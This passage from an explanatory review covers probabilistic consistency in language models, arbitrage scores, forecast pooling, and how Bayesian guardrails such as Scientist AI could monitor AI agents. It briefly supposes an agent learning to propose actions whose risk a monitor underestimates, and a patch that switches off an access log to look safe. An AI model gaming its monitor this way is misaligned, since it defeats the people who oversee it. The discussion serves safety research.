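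*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to reasoning in words. A second language model estimated the probability the first assigned to a claim, before and after the first reasoned about it. The paper then fitted a straight line predicting the change in probability from the starting probability. For a Bayesian the slope is zero. With a slope of 0.2, a model that started at 0.8 would on average move 0.12 further upwards than one that started at 0.2.

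The questions were about future events, opinions posted for debate on Reddit, and whether a conference would accept a paper. Positive slopes were widespread, meaning models tended to move towards the answer they already favoured. Where the true answers were known, steeper slopes were associated with less accurate forecasts.

Random errors in the ratings can't explain the positive slope, because they would push it below zero. But a rater that underestimated confidence early in an answer could produce one. Checking the results with several raters makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The slope also misses some violations. For example, a model that raised every probability by 0.1 would have a slope of zero.

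*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that language models generally violate the rule, although they had set out to challenge the assumption that models cannot update as Bayesians. They tested both whether models were internally consistent and whether they reached an independently calculated posterior.

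These findings are compatible, since models can trend towards the rule and still be far from it. The 2025 comparison also used models trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns them into assistants. Falck and colleagues suggested that this further training might explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin tosses than the largest GPT-3.

### Arbitrage as a score

Forecasts can't be checked for accuracy until the outcomes are known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that doesn't require outcomes. The score is the profit a bettor could guarantee if the model's probabilities were the prices of a Hanson market maker with b = 1.

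Suppose a model gives a candidate's victory a probability of 0.5 and gives the candidate's failure to win 0.6. A bettor can move these prices to 0.45 and 0.55 and gain about 0.01 whoever wins. If the model gives a claim probability p and its denial probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but they allow a profit of 0.057 because the logarithmic rule penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

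Paleka and colleagues applied ten kinds of check to eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on a claim and its denial.

They then compared the profits with each forecaster's Brier score, its average squared error. The correlation was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The most informative check was whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 respectively. Checking whether the probabilities of a claim and its denial sum to 1 gave correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. One possible reason for the difference is that a forecaster can pass the denial check by answering 0.5 to everything, but those answers fail the conditional check.

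Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not much more weakly than the overall arbitrage score did. Much of the link between arbitrage and Brier scores could therefore exist because better models do better on most tests, as Paleka and colleagues partly acknowledge.

Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer related questions, then replaced its forecasts with the bettor's corrected prices. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. The result is compatible with the theorem that moving to the nearest coherent prices always reduces total squared loss, because the theorem covers the whole group of claims and the gain can be tiny. For example, a forecast of 0.5 that the candidate wins and 0.6 for the denial would be corrected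 to 0.45 and 0.55. If the candidate wins, the squared error on the first claim rises from 0.250 to 0.303 and the error on the denial falls from 0.360 to 0.303, so the total improves by only 0.005.

### Consistency in newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They asked each model for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. They asked 14 questions for each of 100 stock-date pairs, each question in a separate session. They then calculated each model's exploitability, the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

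In one example, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the combined range. Buying a third of a share in each range and selling a third of a share in the combined range guarantees a profit of 0.011.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216. More consistent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The data could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by profit, the measure of consistency, but only 32 by Brier score.

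Andrews and Sarkar varied the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B only. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" raised the profit significantly, and some irrelevant remarks raised it about tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also made the answers less consistent. Randomness was not the main cause of the inconsistency, since 95% of answers were identical across five repetitions. When the model received all 14 questions at once, the profit fell almost to zero, which suggests that it can produce consistent probabilities when it sees the related questions together. All of this evidence comes from stock returns, and the ranking of the models might change with different prompts.

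### Different answers to the same question

Dragonevskiy, whose theory of local consistency limits how many claims a bettor may combine, also ran five experiments on small models. The first used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. It covered 600 groups of related claims in three answer formats, such as yes or no in Russian and true or false in English. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model. The highest median was 0.024, which met that condition.

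Dragonevskiy then examined the data more closely and found larger profits from betting across formats. A bettor who bought a claim in the format where the model rated it lower, and sold it in the other, made an average of 0.15 per unit staked against the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.02 against the 3-billion Qwen model and 0.06 against the 7-billion one.

The median profit against the 7-billion-parameter model was zero on claims about capital cities, but 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths. A bettor can win at most 0.5 from two answers, so the model was often nearly certain of contradictory claims about heights and lengths. These patterns are weaker evidence than the planned test because Dragonevskiy looked for them after seeing the results. Reading the models' probabilities was also error-prone. Dragonevskiy discarded one complete run because a Russian answer option shared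 its first letter with the word for "true", which had inverted the answers.

### Imitating authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy also proves a theorem about how such contradictions could arise. Suppose half of the training text about a claim comes from an author who always asserts it, and half from one who always denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20%. A perfect imitator gives a probability of 0.8 that the text will assert the claim when the prompt is formal, and 0.2 when it is informal. A bettor who buys one share at 0.2 and sells one at 0.8 makes 0.6 whether or not the claim is true.

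If each author uses their preferred style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two answers differ by ρ. A larger model or more text of the same kind would not remove this difference, because both answers are correct predictions of the text.

One could object that nothing is wrong with such a model, since it is a Bayesian mixture whose hypotheses are authors, and it correctly treats style as evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees, but argues that a user's wording is not evidence about whether the claim is true, so an assistant should give the same answer to both prompts.

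Both points are right, because they concern different probabilities. The imitator's 0.8 is a good estimate of how likely the text is to assert the claim, but a bad estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. The theorem shows that a model can learn to predict text perfectly without learning how likely claims are to be true. It does not establish why the tested models contradicted themselves, because their developers had trained them further to follow instructions.

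### Training a model against a trader

In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions. Half the runs added a penalty equal to the largest profit a trader could make by betting on a claim and its denial, or on one claim in two formats. The negation error is half the distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities of a claim and its denial. Its median fell from 0.331 to 0.003.

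However, two of the four runs with the trader became uninformative and did no better than chance on questions that required combining several facts. Dragonevskiy found two ways a model can become uninformative and leave the trader nothing to exploit. It can answer 0.5 to everything, or it can give extreme answers that agree with each other but have little to do with the truth.

The third experiment added a calibration term, a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs now met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85%, compared with 83% for training on facts alone. As part of the fifth experiment, Dragonevskiy trained the model with the calibration term but no trader, to separate their effects:

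| Training | Median negation error | Mean profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration term and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The calibration term accounts for part of the improvement on denials, but only the trader reduced the differences between formats. The trader also made a similar model, Phi-3.5-mini, more consistent without reducing its accuracy.

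Training was less stable at 7 billion parameters. In the fourth experiment, one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, though four short follow-up runs with weaker trader penalties or stronger calibration terms did not collapse. At 1.5 billion parameters, the same experiment replaced the perfect trader with a small neural network. Half of the available bets relied on false relationships between claims, and the network received no information about which ones. It learned to put about 75% of its budget on the valid bets.

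The fifth experiment also revealed a problem with the original measurements. In every type of check, at least nine in ten of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's answers were above about 95% or below about 5%. The larger model's low median profit may therefore reflect extreme confidence as much as good judgement. SmolLM3, by contrast, was much more confident about real facts than about fictional ones.

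Dragonevskiy's evidence for the training method is promising but narrow. The test claims came from the same template families as the training claims, and nobody has tried the method on ordinary prose. Dragonevskiy also kept the advance plans in private files instead of submitting them to a registry.

### Pooling several models' forecasts

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an automated forecasting system, found that averaging several independent forecasts of the same question was much better than using one. The benefit levelled off after a handful of forecasts, and the median of ten worked about as well as the mean.

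Different models can also make up for each other's errors. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used forecasts from 70 systems in 16 groups, where the systems in each group had all answered the same 1,000 or more questions. They left out the most accurate system in each group and paired the others, using weights learned from separate data. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the excluded system, and in all 16 the best pair's Brier score was within 5% of that system's. The groups averaged about 70 pairs, so finding one good pair is easier than knowing in advance which to use. Adding more systems did not consistently help.

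*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* tested averaging models' predictions with weights that change from question to question. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each learned from past payouts how much to stake, using a small network that takes the model's internal state as input. On medical exam questions, the plain average was right 76.5% of the time, the best single model 79.8% and the stake-weighted average 81.2%. A central program with access to every model's internal state reached 82.7%. On general-knowledge questions, the stake-weighted average beat the plain average by less than two percentage points and did not beat the best single model.

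Stakes helped most when one participant had private information. When only one of eight copies of a model could read a relevant abstract, accuracy rose from 67.2% with a plain average to 87.1% with stakes.

Simulated trading has worked less well when the traders are alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B $100 each and let them trade through Hanson's market maker. Each question had two possible answers and invited a common misconception. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. A market of forty copies was right 69.6% of the time.

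The copies tended to make the same mistakes. If N forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The correlation here was 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4, and a thousand would be worth hardly more. Different model families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth 2.2. Begin and colleagues traced part of the problem to training on people's preferences between answers. In one 8-billion model, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

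They also compared the market with a debate in which the agents exchanged arguments. With one hostile agent among ten, the debate scored 74.0% and the market 67.6%. With nine hostile agents, the debate fell to 44.0% and the market to 59.6%. The experiment does not test the Kelly market, because the agents staked money by a rule of thumb and almost always claimed to be at least 90% confident.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the plain average of several language models' forecasts was less accurate than a human prediction market. Its Brier score was about twice as high, even after an adjustment for the market's continual updating. An earlier study had found that a pool of models matched a human crowd, but that crowd was made up of volunteers who each forecast at a single point in time. Traders in the market could choose subjects they knew and respond to each other's bets. The 2026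 result is for a plain average, so it does not show how well the best AI forecasting systems would do.

Neither Peng and colleagues nor Begin and colleagues tested weights updated by Bayes' rule, and the trials of the staking method did not include them either. Such weights would be easy to add, and the usual regret bound would apply. But they usually concentrate on the better member of a pair, so they might not reproduce the gains that Peng and colleagues found unless each hypothesis were a fixed weighting of the pair.

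## What people can inspect and guarantee in each design

Tests of a language model's answers can reveal contradictions, but not why the model gives those answers. A system that pools predictors also keeps a record of each predictor's weight and when it changed. How much people can learn from this record depends on what the predictors are and what their weights mean.

### A posterior over stated hypotheses

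A Bayesian mixture is easiest to inspect when each hypothesis is a statement a person can read. The reader can see which hypotheses have the most weight, recalculate the forecast, and trace each change in weight to an observation. These checks help little in a mixture like Solomonoff's, whose hypotheses are arbitrary programs.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a readable system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates hypotheses about causes and effects, in ordinary or formal language, and is meant to weight them by their posterior probabilities, with a prior that favours short hypotheses. A neural network called the inference machine then answers questions by approximating the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. The system is meant to have no goals of its own.

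People could read the hypotheses but not the network's calculations. In the proposal's analogy, the network is like a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but still judges everyday splashes by intuition. Users could ask for a more detailed explanation of any part of an answer. An explanation would be a chain of statements, each with a probability given the ones before it, so three statements at 0.9 each would have a probability of about 0.73 of all being true.

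No system can consider every hypothesis, so the world model may miss a good one. Bengio and his colleagues compare the search to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, which measures height only where you are. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories, so that it considers the ones people have already thought of. Limited computing also favours hypotheses that need little computation. For large molecules, the rules of chemistry would get more weight than the equations of quantum physics, which are more accurate but too slow to apply. Many of the hypotheses that such a system relies on would therefore be useful approximations that are, strictly speaking, false.

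### A bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If that member is in the minority, the committee's average may greatly underestimate a danger. The highest estimate from any member can't be lower than the correct one, but using the highest estimate could let a single implausible theory block every action.

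Their compromise is to consult only plausible hypotheses. The method ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Then

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any hypothesis it keeps.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step and for every proposed action, provided that

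α < δ × prior probability of the true hypothesis.

Suppose three hypotheses have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and an action's chance of causing harm under them is 0.001, 0.02 and 0.6. The weighted average chance of harm is about 0.009. With α = 0.05, the method drops the third hypothesis, so the bound on the chance of harm is 0.02. But if the true hypothesis had a prior of 0.1 and we want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005, so the method keeps all three hypotheses and the bound rises to 0.6.

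The proof and the method of acting only where the leading hypotheses agree both rely on the true hypothesis being unlikely to lose most of its weight. A simpler version of the result applies to observations drawn independently from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm will not underestimate the harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent of its earlier actions.

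Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten options. An unusually high reward caused an explosion and ended the run. The agent knew ten yes-or-no features of each option but not which features raised the reward, which left 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. Guaranteeing 95% confidence would require α to be below 0.00005.

With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average probability of harm. A strict guarantee therefore left little reward even in a small problem where the true hypothesis was certain to be on the list.

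If the true hypothesis is missing, the bound can fail without warning in the data. Suppose an accident happens once in a million observations and a hypothesis puts the chance at one in a billion. Over 10,000 observations, this error adds only 0.06 on average to the hypothesis's total log loss. A slight advantage in predicting ordinary events would be enough to put it in the lead.

Finding the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior. A neural network that estimates the risk will also make mistakes, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. The 2024 paper leaves both problems open.

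### Whether training produces a dangerous predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examines part of the approximation problem, namely how likely training is to produce a network with dangerous errors. The Predictor estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Most of its training data record that someone made a claim, and the truth of the claim is a separate, unobserved variable. This separates predicting what an author will assert from predicting whether it is true. Training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its forecasts, so it earns no reward for causing a bank panic that it has predicted.

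Code separate from the Predictor decides whether to release its answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of someone asking whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm. Because of that risk, the code returns "no prediction".

The main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

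A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialized Predictors by their score on the training objective and define R as the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that fraction.

The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the safety case depends on C and R being small. In practice, nobody can calculate either. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a mental-health chatbot might harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 of its messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000).

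The paper offers this number only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on assuming independence across users. A network that underestimates one kind of harm would probably do so for every user. If one in a million Predictors in some group had this flaw, R would be at least one in a million regardless of the number of users. Researchers could disprove a proposed value of R by finding too many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

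The theory still assumes that the class of possible causal models includes a correct one. It measures safety against the posterior, so it doesn't cover dangers that don't show up in the data. It also excludes deliberate misuse and larger agents built around the Predictor. A cautious guardrail can still withhold useful answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that describes the aims of training. LawZero (2026) announced in July that computing resources donated by Nvidia will help it train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

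Users could inspect some of the Predictor's reasoning. A component called the Explainer proposes relevant statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. But the network's internal calculations may contain information missing from these statements. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved this problem.

### A record of trades

In a market, people can read the prices, the orders and each trader's profits. How easily they can trace a price to particular traders depends on the type of market. Hanson's market maker handles one trade at a time, so its record shows who moved the price, how far, and what it cost them. In a Kelly market, everyone trades at once, but the price is a weighted average. If trader i has a fraction wᵢ of the money and believes pᵢ, removing that trader changes the price from p to

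(p − wᵢpᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ).

A logical inductor also finds prices that balance all the orders at once, so no single trader moves the price on its own. An investigator could measure one trader's effect on a given day by rerunning that day's price search without it. In the earlier example with two traders whose orders stop at prices of 0.9 and 0.3, removing the second raises the price from 0.7 to 0.9. The rerun doesn't capture how the removed trader's earlier trades may have changed other traders' orders.

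Each trader in a logical inductor submits a formula, so the investigator could also calculate what the trader would have ordered at any other price. But the program that writes the formula may be a neural network or thousands of lines of code that nobody understands. A long series of profits shows that the program has found some pattern the market missed, but not what the pattern is or whether the program estimates how likely the claims it trades are to be true.

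### Whether wealth measures truth

A trader's wealth can be a misleading measure of how true its model of the world is. Richard Ngo, who compared traders to scientific theories, points out that traders compete for wealth, whereas many theories can be mostly true at once. Suppose a good theory has 60% of the money and its rival has 40%. If six slightly different versions of the good theory split its money equally, each has 10% and the rival looks like the best theory.

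Bayesian weights become diluted in the same way, but the smaller weights make sense because at most one of six conflicting versions can be exactly true, and the sum of their weights is the probability that one of them is. All six can be approximately true, however, and neither wealth nor posterior probability measures how close a version is to the truth. Grouping similar traders helps only as long as the groups don't overlap.

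Wealth also depends on disagreeing with the market, so a Kelly bettor who always agrees with the price never makes money, even if the price is always right. Another bettor might lose 1% of its wealth on each of 99 questions, then give a probability of 0.9 to a true claim priced at 0.1. That last bet multiplies its wealth by nine, leaving it with 3.3 times what it started with. Its total log loss is also lower than the first bettor's, but the first bettor would give better advice on an ordinary question.

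In a logical inductor, a trader's wealth depends partly on its place in an arbitrarily chosen list. A commenter on Ngo's essay notes that the algorithm works with any computable list of traders, so the starting budgets do not reflect anything the traders have done. Moving a trader from first to twentieth place would cut its starting weight by a factor of about 500,000. Profits do let a trader place larger orders later, so the commenter goes slightly too far in concluding that wealth has little meaning in this algorithm. A reader of the record would have to separate these profits from the starting budget.

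The commenter thinks wealth means more in the auction for boundedly rational inductive agents, where a hypothesis that runs out of money can no longer act. Ngo suggests asking what a measure of truth is for. If we use it to decide how far to trust a model over habits that have worked in the past, knowing a trader's rank among its competitors isn't enough, because they may all be bad.

### A promise without an explanation

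Of the three designs, an expert algorithm has the strongest guarantee but provides the least explanation. Its regret bound holds even if no expert is right, and anyone with the table of losses can check the bound and recalculate every weight.

The table shows why the algorithm gave weight to an expert, but not why the expert made its forecast. People can inspect the experts' reasoning if the experts are readable rules, but the guarantee is the same for unreadable ones.

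*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a regret guarantee and a limit on harm for a Bayesian agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting on its own plans risky. The agent's average shortfall from the best mentor shrinks to zero, and its own plans will not cause any given event with a short description until a mentor has caused it. Both guarantees depend on how good the mentors are, and the paper leaves a version that a computer could run to future work.

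The table below compares the three designs. A Kelly market has the same guarantee as an expert algorithm under log loss, so the market column describes a logical inductor instead.

| | Bayesian mixture | Logical inductor | Expert algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | One hypothesis on the list is true | Traders run in polynomial time and their orders change continuously with prices | Answers arrive before the next forecast |
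| Guarantee | Harm stays below the cautious bound with a chosen probability | No such trader can exploit the prices | Total loss stays close to the best expert's |
| Time scale | Every step, if α is small enough | The long run, with no computable deadline | Any stated number of rounds |
| Readable object | Hypotheses and their weights | Prices, trades and profits | Experts' losses and weights |
| Main failure | The true hypothesis is missing or the posterior is badly approximated | Prices are wrong on the day someone needs them | Every expert is poor |

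### Checking advice about a piece of code

*AI Safety* (2026) describes how Scientist AI could supervise an agent that is trying to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the consequences, and separate code would allow the patch, request further checks or human approval, or block it. Suppose the patch changes how a website handles uploaded files, and an AI adviser estimates a 6% chance that this change will let outsiders read private files. A human reviewer has to decide whether to rely on that estimate.

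If the adviser is a Bayesian mixture, the reviewer might see this:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of a leak | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch checks every file name | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| It skips the check for compressed files | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| Its author planted a secret way in | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

Most of the risk comes from the second hypothesis, which is easy to test. The reviewer uploads a compressed file with a forbidden name, and the website rejects it. If this result had a 10% chance under the second hypothesis and was certain under the others, the forecast falls to 2.6%. About four fifths of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a secret way in, so the reviewer should next examine the author's other changes. If the harm bound still includes that hypothesis, it stays at 95% and the patch remains blocked.

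The reviewer can't see a hypothesis that nobody listed, such as a flaw in the library that unpacks the files. The training data may also record only the leaks that someone noticed. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses, one about when harm occurs and one about when someone records it. As long as the recording works, both fit any data equally well. A patch that also switched off the access log might look safe under the second hypothesis. With a small enough α, the cautious method would probably keep both hypotheses, so it could block the patch if the first one counts tampering with the log as harm.

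Now suppose the 6% is the price in a Kelly market with three traders. A program that follows data through the code has 50% of the money and gives a leak a 1% chance. A neural network trained on past flaws has 30% of the money and gives a leak a 15% chance. A rule based on the size of the patch has 20% of the money and gives a leak a 5% chance. Without the neural network, the price would be 2.1%, so the reviewer knows to investigate the network. Its trading record may show that it made its money on flaws in file uploads, which would be a reason to take its estimate seriously, or on something unrelated.

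The network's bet may come without an explanation. To locate the suspected flaw, the reviewer could open a market on each part of the patch, or change one line at a time and see when the network's forecast falls. Settling the bets is harder. A discovered leak settles a claim quickly, but a claim that the patch has no flaw may never settle. A claim that someone will find a flaw within a year does settle, but the result partly depends on how hard people look.

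With an expert algorithm, the reviewer would start with the adviser's record. Suppose the adviser has used a pool of 1,000 experts with equal starting weights to assess 1,000 patches, ten of which had flaws. Its total log loss is 40 and the best expert's is 36. The difference of 4 is within the bound of 6.9. Someone who gave every patch a 1% chance of a flaw would have lost 56, so the adviser has learned something useful.

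None of this shows whether the current patch is safe. The whole shortfall of 4 could come from a single flawed patch, if the adviser gave a 2% chance that it was flawed and the best expert was certain that it was. The reviewer could read the forecasts of the experts with the most weight, but would need some other way to find out why those experts made them.

For some parts of the question, the reviewer could ask for a proof instead of a probability. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that checking a proof is easier than finding one, and ordinary software can check a proof reliably even if a neural network wrote it. An adviser of any of the three kinds could supply a proof that the patched code never opens a file outside the upload folder, and the reviewer would not have to trust the adviser's weights or prices. The proof would still depend on a correct description of the system around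 the code, including how the server handles links from that folder to private files.
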